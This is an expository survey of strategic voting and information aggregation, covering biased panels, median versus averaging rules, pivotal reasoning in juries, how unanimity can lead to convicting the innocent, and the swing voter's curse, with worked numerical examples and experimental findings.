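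Members with larger biases exaggerate more. As the panel grows, the most biased members begin to report 0 or 100 regardless of their signals, and more moderate members later do the same. Rausser and colleagues found that in the limit the outcome no longer depends on anyone's signal. If half of a very large panel is biased upward and the other half is equally biased downward, the average will be close to 50 whether the true figure is 20 or 80.

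Large polls work better in Morgan and Stocken's model than under a mechanical average because the policymaker knows that most answers are uninformative and can infer a lot from a small change in the results. A mechanical average gives the few informative reports almost no weight.

Rausser and colleagues showed that honest reporting is an equilibrium when all the members have the same bias and the authority's rule takes that bias into account. This equilibrium gives every member the result they would choose if all the signals were public. The conflict over the average therefore comes from differences between the members' aims, and a panel with a shared aim can use the average without losing information.

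### Being the median is itself evidence

Taking the median gives members less reason to exaggerate in opposite directions than taking the average does. As Rausser and colleagues point out, the member whose report is the median moves the decision one for one, however large the panel. To raise the decision by 5 points, that member doesn't need to add 50 points to their report, as they would if a panel of 10 were averaged, or 500 on a panel of 100.

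But Moulin's theorem assumes people know their own ideal points. When reports are clues about a common state, a person's ideal point depends partly on signals she hasn't seen, and the median is no longer strategyproof.

Suppose three residents all want to spend the average of their three signals, each of which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A resident with a signal of 80 expects each of the other signals to be 50 on average, so if the choice were hers alone, she would spend (80 + 50 + 50)/3, or 60.

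Under the median rule, though, her exact report matters only if it is the middle one. If higher signals lead to higher reports, this happens when one of the other signals is below 80 and the other is above it. On average, the lower one is then 40 and the higher one is 90. Her best report is therefore (80 + 40 + 90)/3, or 70, which differs from both her signal and the amount she would choose alone.

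In *Voting with Interdependent Values*, Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2022) use a general version of this formula, which they credit to Grüner and Kiel. Each person's ideal is a weighted average of their own signal and the mean of everyone else's, with a weight of w on their own. In equilibrium, a person with signal s reports:

w × s + (1 − w) × ½ × (average signal below s + average signal above s)

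In the three-resident example, w is one third. When w is 1, other people's signals don't matter, and the formula reduces to Moulin's case, in which people report their own ideals. For any other weight, the best report depends on how signals are distributed and on how others turn signals into reports.

The median also wastes information. If the three residents' signals are 10, 80 and 90, they all want to spend 60, but the median rule spends 70. It would still spend 70 if the lowest signal were 0 or 50. Averaging would give 60, and since the residents have the same aims, none would have a reason to lie.

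Gershkov and colleagues asked whether a cleverer rule could always choose what the median person would want if all the signals were public. They showed that such a rule exists when signals have only two possible values, because people then can't exaggerate how strong their evidence is. When signals can take any value on a scale, no such rule exists if people put some weight on others' signals but would still disagree after seeing them all.

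### Which rule does better

When people differ in their aims and also hold useful evidence, the average does better than the median only if biases are small enough, according to a comparison by Grüner and Kiel that Rausser and colleagues describe. In Grüner and Kiel's examples with biased members, the average performed worse as the group grew from three people to seven.

Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, reached a conclusion more favourable to averaging by letting the designer limit which reports people may submit. He judged the rules by the group's total welfare and assumed that every signal within a range was equally likely. With the best limits, averaging does better than the median for any number of people, however much their ideals depend on one another's signals. In large groups, this also holds for a broad class of other distributions.

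A simple case suggests why limits help. In a group of 100 people, each person's ideal outcome is a settled taste, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each knows only their own. Everyone expects an outcome of about 50, so under averaging, nearly everyone whose ideal is above 50 reports 100 and nearly everyone whose ideal is below 50 reports 0. If 56 people have ideals above 50, the outcome is about 56. Those 56 ideals average about 75 and the other 44 average about 25, so honest reports would average about 53. The median ideal is about 55, which is nearly as far from the honest average as the strategic average is.

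If the designer accepts only reports from 25 to 75, the same 56 people report 75 and the other 44 report 25, which gives an average of 53. They still exaggerate as much as the limits allow, but their reports are now right on average for each side. But to choose these limits, the designer must already know roughly how people's ideals are distributed. If nearly everyone wanted more than 80, the same limits would cap the outcome at 75, while the ordinary median would be above 80.

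## Voting as if one's own vote decides

Under the median rule, a resident's exact report matters only if it is the middle one, so she has to consider what that would imply about everyone else's signals. A voter choosing between two options has a similar problem, because her vote matters only when it is pivotal. In all other cases, the outcome is the same however she votes, so they give her no reason to prefer either vote. A rational voter therefore chooses the vote that is better when she is pivotal, however rarely that happens.

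To do this, a juror works out how likely guilt would be if her vote were pivotal:

odds of guilt if pivotal = prior odds × (chance of her signal if guilty ÷ chance if innocent) × (chance of being pivotal if guilty ÷ chance if innocent)

A sincere voter uses only the first two terms. A *strategic* voter uses all three and votes to convict if the resulting probability of guilt exceeds her threshold of doubt. If she is equally likely to be pivotal whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, the third term is 1 and her strategic and sincere votes are the same.

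A voter can vote as if her vote decides the outcome without believing that it will, just as people choose a smoke alarm by thinking about a fire they don't expect.

### Five jurors and a four-vote rule

Suppose five jurors vote at the same time, without discussion, and four votes are needed to convict. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, signals are 70% accurate, and every juror wants to convict if guilt is more likely than not. If one juror gets a signal of innocence, the probability of guilt on that signal alone is 30%, so a vote to acquit is both informative and sincere.

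If the other four vote informatively, she is pivotal only when exactly three of them vote guilty, which happens 41% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 8% of the time if not. If her own signal is innocent, there are then three guilty signals and two innocent ones. Two pairs cancel, which leaves one guilty signal and a 70% probability of guilt, so she should vote to convict. If her own signal is guilty, there are four guilty signals against one and guilt is 93% likely, so her best vote is to convict whichever signal she gets.

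Every juror can reason this way, so informative voting by all five is not an equilibrium. But if they all voted guilty regardless of their signals, nobody could infer anything from the votes. In one equilibrium between these extremes, jurors with a guilty signal always vote guilty and those with an innocent signal vote guilty about 18% of the time. Guilty votes are then weaker evidence of guilt. A juror with an innocent signal who assumes she is pivotal puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50%, so she is willing to vote either way.

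### Sincere voting as a hidden premise

It might seem that the unusual voting rule caused the problem. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that it can also arise under simple majority rule. The jury theorem they examined has five premises:

1. One of two options is better, but nobody knows which.
2. Everyone wants the better option and has the same prior belief.
3. Each person has a private signal, and these signals are independent given the state.
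4. Everyone votes at once, and the majority wins.
5. Everyone votes sincerely.

The fifth premise doesn't follow from the other four, because sincere voting by everyone may not be an equilibrium.

With the five jurors' 70% signals, majority rule causes no difficulty. A juror is pivotal if the other four split two to two. Their signals cancel, so she should follow her own. Suppose instead that jurors get a guilty signal 90% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 40% of the time if he is innocent. A guilty signal alone makes guilt 69% likely and an innocent one makes it 14% likely, so sincere jurors follow their signals. But innocent signals are stronger evidence, and two of them far outweigh two guilty ones. If the others split evenly, a juror with a guilty signal should put the probability of guilt at only 24% and vote to acquit.

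In this second case, requiring four votes would make honest voting an equilibrium. If all the signals were public, guilt would be 24% likely with three guilty signals out of five and 81% likely with four, so four is the right number to require. Austen-Smith and Banks found that, in general, informative voting by equally competent voters is an equilibrium only when the voting rule is the best one for combining informative votes.

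### Why a shared aim helps

Austen-Smith and Banks concluded that nobody had yet shown why rational voters should do better together than alone. McLennan gave a reason in 1998, and *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections* (Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga, 2021) applied the same argument to elections with many options.

Suppose that all the jurors want only a correct verdict, and that they follow the plan that most often produces one. No juror can do better by deviating alone, because any deviation that helped her would also make the jury more accurate, and no plan is more accurate than this one. The best plan is therefore an equilibrium. Since honest voting is one of the available plans, the best equilibrium is at least as accurate as honest voting. If the accuracy of honest voting approaches certainty as the jury grows, so does the accuracy of the best equilibrium.

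The five jurors with 70% signals illustrate the argument:

| How the jurors vote | Votes required | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All follow their signals | 4 | 74.9% |
| Those with innocent signals vote guilty 18% of the time | 4 | 76.6% |
| One always votes guilty and four follow their signals | 4 | 78.4% |
| All follow their signals | 3 | 83.7% |

The third plan is the best available under the four-vote rule, and it is an equilibrium. The juror who always votes guilty in effect lowers a standard that was too high. But strategic voting only partly makes up for the bad rule, since honest voting under simple majority does better.

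McLennan's argument shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that a group will reach it. If all five jurors always vote guilty, no single juror can change the verdict, so this is also an equilibrium, even though the verdict is right only half the time.

### Large elections with differing preferences

When people have different aims, some may have a reason to deviate from the plan that is best for the group. Large elections in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model still fully aggregate information, because voters reason as if their own vote decides the outcome.

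Suppose the flood-wall town votes on a wall of fixed height, which needs 60% of the vote to pass. The state is the share of homes at risk, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Each resident's chance of having seen water at her door equals that share. She wants the wall if she expects the share to be above her personal cutoff, and cutoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If everyone knew the state, the wall would pass whenever more than 60% of homes were at risk.

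Under sincere voting, residents who saw water expect 67% of homes to be at risk, and the others expect 33%. So the third of residents with the lowest cutoffs vote yes, the third with the highest cutoffs vote no, and the middle third vote yes only if they saw water. If 70% of homes are at risk, only 57% vote yes and the proposal to build the wall fails, although 70% of residents would want the wall if they knew the risk. The proposal passes only if more than 80% of homes are at risk, however large the electorate.

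Strategic voters correct for this. In a large election, the yes vote is likely to land exactly on 60% only if the share of homes at risk is close to one value, which in equilibrium is also 60%. A resident who supposes that her vote is pivotal can therefore infer that about 60% of homes are at risk. Whatever her signal, she votes yes if her cutoff is well below 60% and no if it is well above. Only residents with cutoffs very close to 60% follow their signals, and their votes push the yes vote above 60% when more than 60% of homes are at risk.

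As the electorate grows, a voter can infer the state more precisely from being pivotal. Her own signal therefore adds less, and a smaller share of voters are close enough to indifference for their signals to sway them. In this example, about 10% of voters follow their signals in a town of 1,000, and about 1% in a city of a million. That 1% is still 10,000 people, while random variation typically moves the yes vote by only about 500. If 70% of homes are at risk, the wall passes about 74% of the time in the town and 98% of the time in the city.

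However, it passes narrowly. The city's expected yes vote is 60.1% when 70% of homes are at risk and 59.6% when only 20% are. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved more generally that a candidate who needs a given percentage to win will almost certainly get very close to it. A narrow result would therefore not show that the evidence was weak or that informed voters would be evenly divided.

The example also suggests why elections generally fail to aggregate information when voters are unsure how preferences are distributed. If residents didn't know how cautious their neighbours were, a yes vote of 60% could mean high risk in a reluctant town or low risk in an eager one. A pivotal voter could then infer the risk less precisely.

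### When good news for some is bad news for others

Residents of this town disagree about how much risk justifies a wall, but learning that more homes are at risk never turns anyone against it. In *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Bhattacharya (2013) considered voters who may react to the same news in opposite ways. He found that information aggregates under any voting rule if a change in beliefs makes a randomly chosen voter more likely to switch towards one option than away from it. When this condition fails, the wrong option can win in some equilibria.

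Suppose a country votes on a trade reform that will help either industry or farming at the other's expense, and nobody is sure which. Industrial workers are 60% of voters and farmers are 40%. With full information, the reform would pass if it helped industry and fail if it helped farming. Bhattacharya (2021), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections*, found three equilibria in large elections of this kind, only one of which produces the full-information result.

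In another, only the people with the most at stake in each group follow their signals. Everyone else votes for the status quo, which always wins. In the third, almost all farmers vote for the reform and all industrial workers vote against it, so it fails by about 60 to 40 even when it would help industry. A tie would require unusually many yes votes from the few farmers who still follow their signals, which is most likely if the reform helps farming. Industrial workers who assume that their own vote decides the outcome therefore conclude that the reform would hurt them, and vote against it.

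Bhattacharya showed that information does aggregate if voters know which option lies further to the left, even if they are unsure of the exact positions. He suggests that his model may help explain why referendums often favour the status quo. Australians have approved only 8 of 44 proposed constitutional amendments, and Americans passed about 41% of statewide ballot initiatives between 1904 and 2019. These figures are weak evidence for the model because proposals fail for many other reasons, such as Australia's rule that an amendment also needs a majority in most of the states.

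### When voters are unsure how good their signals are

Strategic voting can also fail to aggregate information when everyone wants the same outcome. Mandler (2012), in *The fragility of information aggregation in large elections*, added a little uncertainty about how often each signal occurs when a given candidate is the better one. He found that a large electorate can then almost certainly elect the candidate who is less likely to be the better choice given all the signals.

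A hypothetical jury of several thousand decides by majority, with guilt and innocence equally likely beforehand. In 98% of trials, 70% of jurors get a guilty signal if the defendant is guilty and 30% get one if he is innocent. The other 2% are lurid trials, in which 90% of jurors get a guilty signal if the defendant is guilty and 80% get one if he is innocent. Jurors can't tell which kind of trial they are in.

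In one equilibrium, jurors with an innocent signal always vote to acquit, and those with a guilty signal vote to convict only about 59% of the time. If the defendant is guilty in an ordinary trial, 70% of jurors have guilty signals, so only about 41% of the jury votes to convict and he goes free. The vote comes close to a tie only in lurid trials, so a juror who supposes that her vote decides the outcome assumes that the trial is lurid. A guilty signal is then weak evidence, which justifies her hesitation to convict.

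This jury reaches the right verdict in about 51% of trials, whereas honest voting would be right in about 99%. Making lurid trials rarer wouldn't remove the bad equilibrium if the jury were large enough. A good equilibrium also exists, in which the jury gets almost all the ordinary trials right, so the jurors' difficulty is coordinating on it.

In other cases, no equilibrium can succeed, because no voting plan can. Barelli and colleagues give the example of voters who care whether a candidate is moderate or extreme but whose signals show only whether she leans left or right. A moderate produces a fairly even mix of signals, while an extremist produces mostly one kind. Under any plan, the candidate's expected vote share changes linearly with the share of left-leaning signals. It can't be above 50% in the middle and below 50% at both ends, so a plan that elects moderates also elects extremists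 on at least one side. They found that alternatives such as approval voting or a supermajority requirement don't solve this problem, and that voters would have to share their signals before voting.

### Whether people reason this way

In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, Esponda and Vespa (2012) tested pivotal reasoning with a problem that needs almost no arithmetic. A participant and two computers voted on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten. The participant knew how many balls were red and how many were blue, but only the computers saw the drawn ball. If it was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a probability that the participant knew, and red otherwise. The participant earned $2 if the majority chose the right colour.

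If the ball is red, the computers have already settled the vote correctly. The participant can change the result only if the ball is blue, so she should always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. By the fortieth round, only 19% of participants who received no feedback had settled on this strategy, compared with 47% of those who learned the result after each round. Hints had little effect. After reading a full explanation of the strategy, 57% of those without feedback and 62% of those with feedback followed it.

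Many of those who failed to reason strategically voted sincerely, for whichever colour was more common in the jar. Some instead chose the colour that the computers were more likely to vote for.

Esponda and Vespa then found that most people could learn from the computers' votes only when they saw them. They let a different group see these votes before voting, and about 78% of the group correctly inferred that the ball was blue when the computers disagreed. But when asked to advise someone who would have to vote without seeing the computers' votes, only 21% of the group gave the right advice throughout.

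*Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (Esponda and Vespa, 2023) reports a similar result. This time the jar held seven white balls and three black ones. Both computers voted white if the ball was white, and they split if it was black, so voting black was always best. About 85% of participants voted white. The share fell to 46% when the researchers asked for a choice that would apply only if the computers disagreed. Another group cast an ordinary vote after learning that it would matter only if the computers disagreed, and 78% of them still chose white. People did better when the question made them imagine that the computers disagreed than when they were only told that their vote would matter in that case.

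Earlier experiments seemed more favourable to the theory. Guarnaschelli and colleagues reported in 2000 that people voted against their signals under a unanimity rule but not under majority rule, as models of strategic voting predict. Esponda and Vespa point out that this could have other causes. For example, a juror whose signal suggests innocence may vote guilty because she doesn't want to be the one person who frees the defendant, without inferring anything about the other votes.

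The effect of failing to reason strategically varies greatly. For the five jurors who need four votes to convict, honest voting is less accurate than the equilibrium in which all five follow the same strategy, but by under two percentage points. In the flood-wall referendum, sincere voters reject the wall whenever between 60% and 80% of homes are at risk, no matter how many people vote. In the jury that occasionally hears a lurid trial, jurors who followed their signals would avoid the mistake that strategic jurors can make.

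## The unanimity rule and convicting the innocent

Many criminal courts convict a defendant only if every juror votes guilty. The usual argument for this rule is that it protects innocent people, though it also lets more guilty people go free. The argument is right if jurors simply follow their signals. Twelve jurors with independent signals that are each correct 70% of the time would convict only about one in two million innocent defendants, but also only 1.4% of guilty ones.

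In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that strategic voting undermines this argument. In their model, the unanimity rule can lead juries to convict the innocent and acquit the guilty at high rates, and a larger jury may convict innocent defendants more often than a smaller one. Many other rules, including simple majority, make both errors much rarer.

### Why jurors stop following their signals

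The model has n jurors who share a threshold of doubt, q. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror gets an independent signal with accuracy p. The jurors vote at the same time, without discussion. The court convicts the defendant if they all vote guilty and acquits him otherwise, so there are no hung juries.

Under the unanimity rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. Suppose twelve jurors each receive a signal that is correct 70% of the time, and eleven of them vote according to their signals. If the twelfth has an innocent signal, her vote matters only when the other eleven have guilty signals. Those ten extra guilty signals make the odds of guilt about 4,800 to 1. She therefore votes guilty even if she requires a 99% probability of guilt to convict, so informative voting is not an equilibrium.

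Voting guilty regardless of signal is not an equilibrium either. If everyone else did so, a juror with an innocent signal would learn nothing from the other votes, and her own vote would decide the verdict. She would therefore vote to acquit, assuming that q is above 1 − p, so that one innocent signal is enough to make her prefer acquittal. It is an equilibrium for everyone to vote to acquit regardless of signal, because no single juror can then bring about a conviction, but Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result concerns equilibria in which votes depend on signals.

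### The equilibrium and its error rates

In the equilibrium that remains, jurors with guilty signals always vote guilty, and jurors with innocent signals vote guilty with some probability v. The chance that any one juror votes guilty is therefore:

if the defendant is guilty: G = p + (1 − p)v

if the defendant is innocent: I = (1 − p) + pv

A juror with an innocent signal will mix her votes in this way only if she is indifferent between them, which means that the odds of guilt, given her signal and eleven guilty votes from the others, must exactly equal her threshold. For n jurors, this condition is:

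(1 − p)/p × (G/I)ⁿ⁻¹ = q/(1 − q)

The first term is the evidence from her own signal, and the second is the evidence from the other n − 1 guilty votes. With twelve jurors, signals that are correct 70% of the time and a threshold of one half, v is 82%. A juror then votes guilty 95% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 88% of the time if he is innocent, so each guilty vote multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.08. Eleven such votes multiply them by 2.33, just enough to cancel her innocent signal.

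The jury convicts an innocent defendant with probability Iⁿ and acquits a guilty one with probability 1 − Gⁿ. With 70% signals and a threshold of one half, these errors vary with the size of the jury as follows:

| Jurors | Guilty votes from jurors with innocent signals | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 48% |
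| 12 | 82% | 21% | 48% |
| Limit as the jury grows | 100% | 23% | 47% |

Neither error disappears as the jury grows, because each juror's chance of voting to acquit falls roughly in inverse proportion to the jury's size. The indifference condition fixes the total evidence in the other jurors' guilty votes, so each vote must reveal less as the number of votes grows, and v must approach 1. But n(1 − v), which determines the expected number of votes to acquit, approaches a constant. An innocent defendant can expect about 1.5 votes to acquit and a guilty one about 0.6, whether the jury has twelve members or twelve thousand. In a very large jury, the chance that nobody votes to acquit is therefore about 23% for an innocent defendant and 53% for a guilty one.

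In general, let R stand for q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p). As the jury grows, the two error rates approach these limits:

innocent defendants convicted: R^(−p/(2p − 1))

guilty defendants acquitted: 1 − R^(−(1 − p)/(2p − 1))

A higher threshold of doubt, q, reduces the limiting probability of a wrongful conviction, but that probability stays above zero as long as signals are imperfect and q is below 1. More accurate signals can increase it. With q = 0.9, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% increases it from about 0.5% to 0.8%, although the limiting probability of a wrongful acquittal falls from about 90% to 70%.

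These jurors are voting sensibly, since honest voting under the same rule would acquit nearly every guilty defendant. If half of all defendants are guilty, honest voting by twelve jurors gives the wrong verdict about 49% of the time, and the strategic equilibrium reduces this to 34%. But one juror deciding alone would be wrong only 30% of the time. The twelve could match that rate in another equilibrium, where eleven always vote guilty and the twelfth decides the verdict.

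### Two very different errors

Feddersen and Pesendorfer give the example of a twelve-person jury in which each juror's private signal is correct 80% of the time. The jurors' threshold of doubt is 0.9, which means they consider convicting an innocent defendant nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

| Votes needed to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
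| 7 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 12 | 0.7% | 65% |

A jury convicts three more innocent defendants in every thousand under unanimity than under the seven-vote rule. The paper's title refers to this error, but unanimity raises the rate of wrongful acquittals far more, from 2% of guilty defendants to about 65%. Even if each wrongful conviction counts nine times as much as a wrongful acquittal, wrongful acquittals account for about nine tenths of the harm from the unanimity rule in this example.

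Seven votes work best here because jurors who could see all twelve signals would need seven guilty ones to convict. Seven guilty signals against five innocent ones make guilt 94% likely, which is above the jurors' threshold, while six against six leaves it at 50%. Jurors can therefore follow their own signals under the seven-vote rule. If the rule requires eight votes, jurors with innocent signals vote guilty about 2% of the time to compensate, and if it requires twelve, they do so 58% of the time.

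### Why allowing some dissent changes the result

If conviction requires a fixed percentage of votes below 100%, the probabilities of convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one both approach zero as the jury grows. Suppose that a jury of 1,000 needs 900 votes to convict, each juror's private signal is correct 70% of the time, and jurors prefer to convict when the probability of guilt exceeds one half. A juror is pivotal if 899 of the others vote guilty and 100 vote to acquit. Only jurors with innocent signals vote to acquit, so each of those 100 votes divides the odds of guilt by 2.33. A pivotal juror with an innocent signal can be undecided only if the 899 guilty votes offset both the 100 acquittal votes and the juror's own signal, so each guilty vote must carry some real evidence of guilt.

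In equilibrium, jurors with innocent signals vote guilty about 79% of the time. On average, 94% of jurors vote guilty if the defendant is guilty and 85% if he is innocent. The 90% required to convict lies between these figures, and with 1,000 votes, chance variation is so small that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals each occur in fewer than one trial in 10,000. Under unanimity, the same jury would convict about 23% of innocent defendants, because a juror's vote matters only when the other 999 all vote guilty, with no votes to acquit to balance them.

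In a jury of twelve, allowing one dissenter makes less difference. With the same signals and threshold, a jury that needs eleven votes to convict convicts 17% of innocent defendants and acquits 36% of guilty ones, compared with 21% and 48% under unanimity. Requiring only seven votes lowers these rates to 4% and 12%.

### Evidence that comes in degrees

A juror's impression of the evidence is rarely just "guilty" or "innocent". She may find the case against the defendant overwhelming, fairly good or barely plausible. The two-signal model leaves out these differences in strength. It also requires jurors with identical evidence to vote at random, which seems an odd way to reach a verdict.

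Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, let signals take any value on a scale, with higher values indicating guilt more strongly. Jurors then don't need to vote at random. Each votes guilty if her signal is above a cutoff, which falls or stays the same as the number of votes required for conviction increases. Only one equilibrium exists in which all jurors use the same cutoff and their votes depend on their signals.

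In one of their examples, the strength of the evidence each juror perceives follows an exponential distribution, with a mean twice as high if the defendant is guilty. Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad, and guilt and innocence are equally likely. Under unanimity, a jury of any size convicts 25% of innocent defendants and acquits 50% of guilty ones. A jury of twelve is exactly as accurate as one juror deciding alone, because each of the twelve votes guilty on evidence only a twelfth as strong as the lone juror would need.

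Duggan and Martinelli also compared how likely a convicted defendant is to be innocent under different rules. They found a condition under which this probability is higher under unanimity than under any other rule, for juries of every size. The exponential example satisfies this condition, as does the two-signal model when the alternative is a supermajority rule. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, if half of all defendants are guilty, about 2% of those convicted under the unanimity rule are innocent, compared with 0.4% under the seven-vote rule.

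Their theorem for large juries matches the two-signal result that errors disappear under every fixed fraction short of unanimity, but not under unanimity. It holds, for example, if no signal can make a juror arbitrarily sure of either guilt or innocence. Their equations imply that wrongful convictions can disappear under unanimity if some signals are practically conclusive evidence of innocence. A juror who recognised a watertight alibi would vote to acquit even if she assumed that everyone else had voted guilty. In a very large jury, someone would probably notice such evidence if it existed, and under unanimity one juror can prevent a conviction.

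### Hung juries and retrials

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant. But in courts that require unanimity for either verdict, a divided jury (a *hung jury*) leads to a mistrial, and prosecutors can try the defendant again. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds mistrials to the model. Coughlan found that honest voting is then an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity produces fewer trial errors than any other rule.

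If a hung jury leads to a retrial, a lone vote to acquit causes a new trial rather than an acquittal. Suppose that twelve jurors, whose signals are each correct 70% of the time, must agree on either verdict, and that after a hung jury a new one starts afresh, at no cost, until some jury agrees. If all the jurors follow their signals, the final verdict will be wrong in only about 1 in 26,000 cases. If eleven jurors have voted guilty and the twelfth has an innocent signal, the chance of convicting an innocent person if she joins them is about 1 in 4,800. She votes to acquit because a later jury will then decide the case with a smaller chance of error.

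She is also pivotal if the other eleven vote to acquit. An acquittal would then be wrong about once in 26,000 cases, which is no worse than leaving the verdict to a later jury. Therefore, she has no reason to vote against her signal in either situation.

But twelve honest jurors with signals this weak would agree in only 1.4% of trials, so a case would need about 72 trials on average. Real juries hang far less often. The National Center for State Courts' *A Profile of Hung Juries* reports that 71% of the US felony jury trials it counted ended in conviction, 19% in acquittal, 6% in a hung jury and 4% in some other mistrial. Many hung cases also never reach a second jury. *Criminal Jury Decision Rules* (2008) cites an American Bar Association estimate that only about a third do. The less likely a retrial is, the closer holding out comes to freeing the defendant, which is its effect in Feddersen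 and Pesendorfer's model.

Kojima and Takagi (2010) supposed that jurors in a retrial know that earlier juries hung, and found that informative voting then can't be an equilibrium under any voting rule unless signals are exactly as accurate for guilty defendants as for innocent ones. If signals are 80% accurate for guilty defendants but 70% accurate for innocent ones, for example, juries that vote informatively hang slightly more often when the defendant is innocent. Each hung jury is then weak evidence of innocence, and after enough of them this evidence would outweigh anything a new juror could infer from her signal and the other votes.

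### Jurors who can't put a number on their doubt

The models so far assume that every juror has a precise prior probability of guilt. A real juror may have only a vague idea of how often defendants are guilty, and may want to guard against the worst possibility. Economists call such a person *ambiguity-averse*. One might hope that such caution would protect innocent defendants.

Ryan (2019), in *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, tested this idea in a model where jurors know only that the prior probability lies within some range. After seeing her signal, each juror revises the whole range with Bayes's rule and chooses the vote with the best expected result under the least favourable probability in it. Ryan proved that under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant is still above some positive level however large the jury, again leaving aside the equilibrium in which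 everyone always acquits.

Ambiguity makes the analysis harder because a juror can no longer consider only the case in which her vote is pivotal. The least favourable probability may depend on how she votes, and to find it she must also consider the cases in which her vote changes nothing. Ambiguity also creates new equilibria, some of them worse than those in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. Suppose that twelve jurors have signals that are 70% accurate, think the prior probability of guilt is somewhere between 20% and 80%, and consider wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal equally bad. In one equilibrium, they all ignore their signals and each votes guilty with probability 94%. The jury then convicts half of the guilty defendants and half of the innocent ones.

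This appeals to an ambiguity-averse juror because it guarantees a 50% chance of a correct verdict whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Voting guilty more often would lower that chance if he were innocent, and voting guilty less often would lower it if he were guilty. After either signal, her range of probabilities is wide enough that both possibilities worry her.

### Testing the prediction in the laboratory

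In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups a decision like a jury's. Each participant had private information about which of two states was true, one corresponding to guilt and the other to innocence. The experiment varied the size of the group (three or six members), the vote needed to convict (majority or unanimous), and whether members deliberated through a nonbinding straw poll before the final vote.

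Individual behaviour roughly matched Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions. Under unanimity, a large share of participants voted guilty even when their private information pointed to innocence. This is evidence of strategic voting, although such votes could have other causes, as Esponda and Vespa point out.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument suggests that unanimity should convict more innocent defendants than majority rule, but Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that it convicted fewer. The model itself predicts this for juries of three. If each signal is correct 70% of the time and wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad, it predicts that three jurors will convict 14% of innocent defendants under unanimity and 22% under majority rule. With six jurors, the predictions are 19% under unanimity and 7% if four votes are enough to convict, so the finding is surprising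 only for the larger group.

For the groups that did not deliberate, Guarnaschelli and colleagues explained why individuals behaved much as predicted while their groups did not. They used *quantal response equilibrium*, a model in which people make mistakes but are less likely to make serious ones, and everyone allows for the mistakes of others. Mistakes matter a great deal under unanimity because one stray vote to acquit blocks a conviction, whereas under majority rule other votes can make up for it.

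A cruder calculation shows how this can reverse which of the two rules convicts more innocent defendants. Suppose that six jurors follow the original equilibrium, except that each accidentally casts the opposite vote 15% of the time. Unanimity then convicts about 10% of innocent defendants, and the four-vote rule convicts about 13%. But the errors also reduce the share of guilty defendants convicted under unanimity from 52% to 22%.

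### From the model to the courtroom

Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that requiring more votes to convict does not necessarily protect innocent defendants. Jurors can respond to a stricter rule by voting guilty on weaker evidence, and this response can outweigh the rule's direct effect. Any argument that unanimity protects the innocent therefore depends on assumptions about how jurors vote.

Their model cannot settle whether unanimous juries convict more innocent people than majority juries would, which is an empirical question. Their twelve-person example fits real trials poorly, because its juries convict 35% of guilty defendants, while American felony juries convicted 71% of all defendants they tried. More accurate signals, or a higher share of guilty defendants, would narrow the gap. But conviction rates alone can't show which rule is safer for the innocent, because courts don't know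 for certain which of the people they convict are innocent. The model also assumes that jurors' mistakes are independent. If they aren't, even a unanimous verdict from honest voters may be weak evidence.

The model's least realistic assumption is that jurors vote without talking. A juror with an innocent signal votes guilty because she supposes that the other eleven saw evidence of guilt. In a real jury room she can ask them, and Coughlan found that even limited communication can make honest voting an equilibrium again. The laboratory result for groups that didn't deliberate therefore tests the voting model, but it is a much less direct guide to how twelve jurors vote after days of discussion.

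## Abstaining in favour of better-informed voters

The jurors in these models must vote either guilty or not guilty. In most elections and many committees people can also abstain, and someone who knows little may help the group by doing so.

Suppose two committee members must choose between options A and B, and a coin toss breaks ties. Both want the better option. The first knows which one it is, while the second knows only that A is better with probability 0.9. If the second abstains, the first decides alone and the committee is always right. If she votes for A, the committee is right only 95% of the time. Her vote makes no difference when A is better, because her colleague votes for A too. When B is better, her vote cancels his and the coin toss gives the wrong result half the time.

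Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder for an oil field is often the bidder who most overestimated its value. A *swing voter* here is a pivotal voter, whose vote, like the winning bid, may decide the outcome only because it is mistaken.

The second committee member abstains because her vote could only make the decision worse. She cares about the result, thinks that A is very probably better and could vote without effort. Her reason is therefore different from not minding who wins, or from staying at home because the polling station is far away. A person who stays at home for that reason might have improved the result by voting.

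### Offsetting committed partisans

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model has three kinds of voters. Partisans of A and partisans of B always vote for their own candidate. Independents want whichever candidate is better, which depends on the state of the world. Some independents know the state, and the rest know only the prior probability that each candidate is better. Voting is free, and nobody knows exactly how many voters of each kind there are.

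Informed independents all vote for the better candidate, so that candidate is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind. An uninformed vote is therefore more likely to change the result if it is for the worse candidate. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for A and voting for B does better by abstaining.

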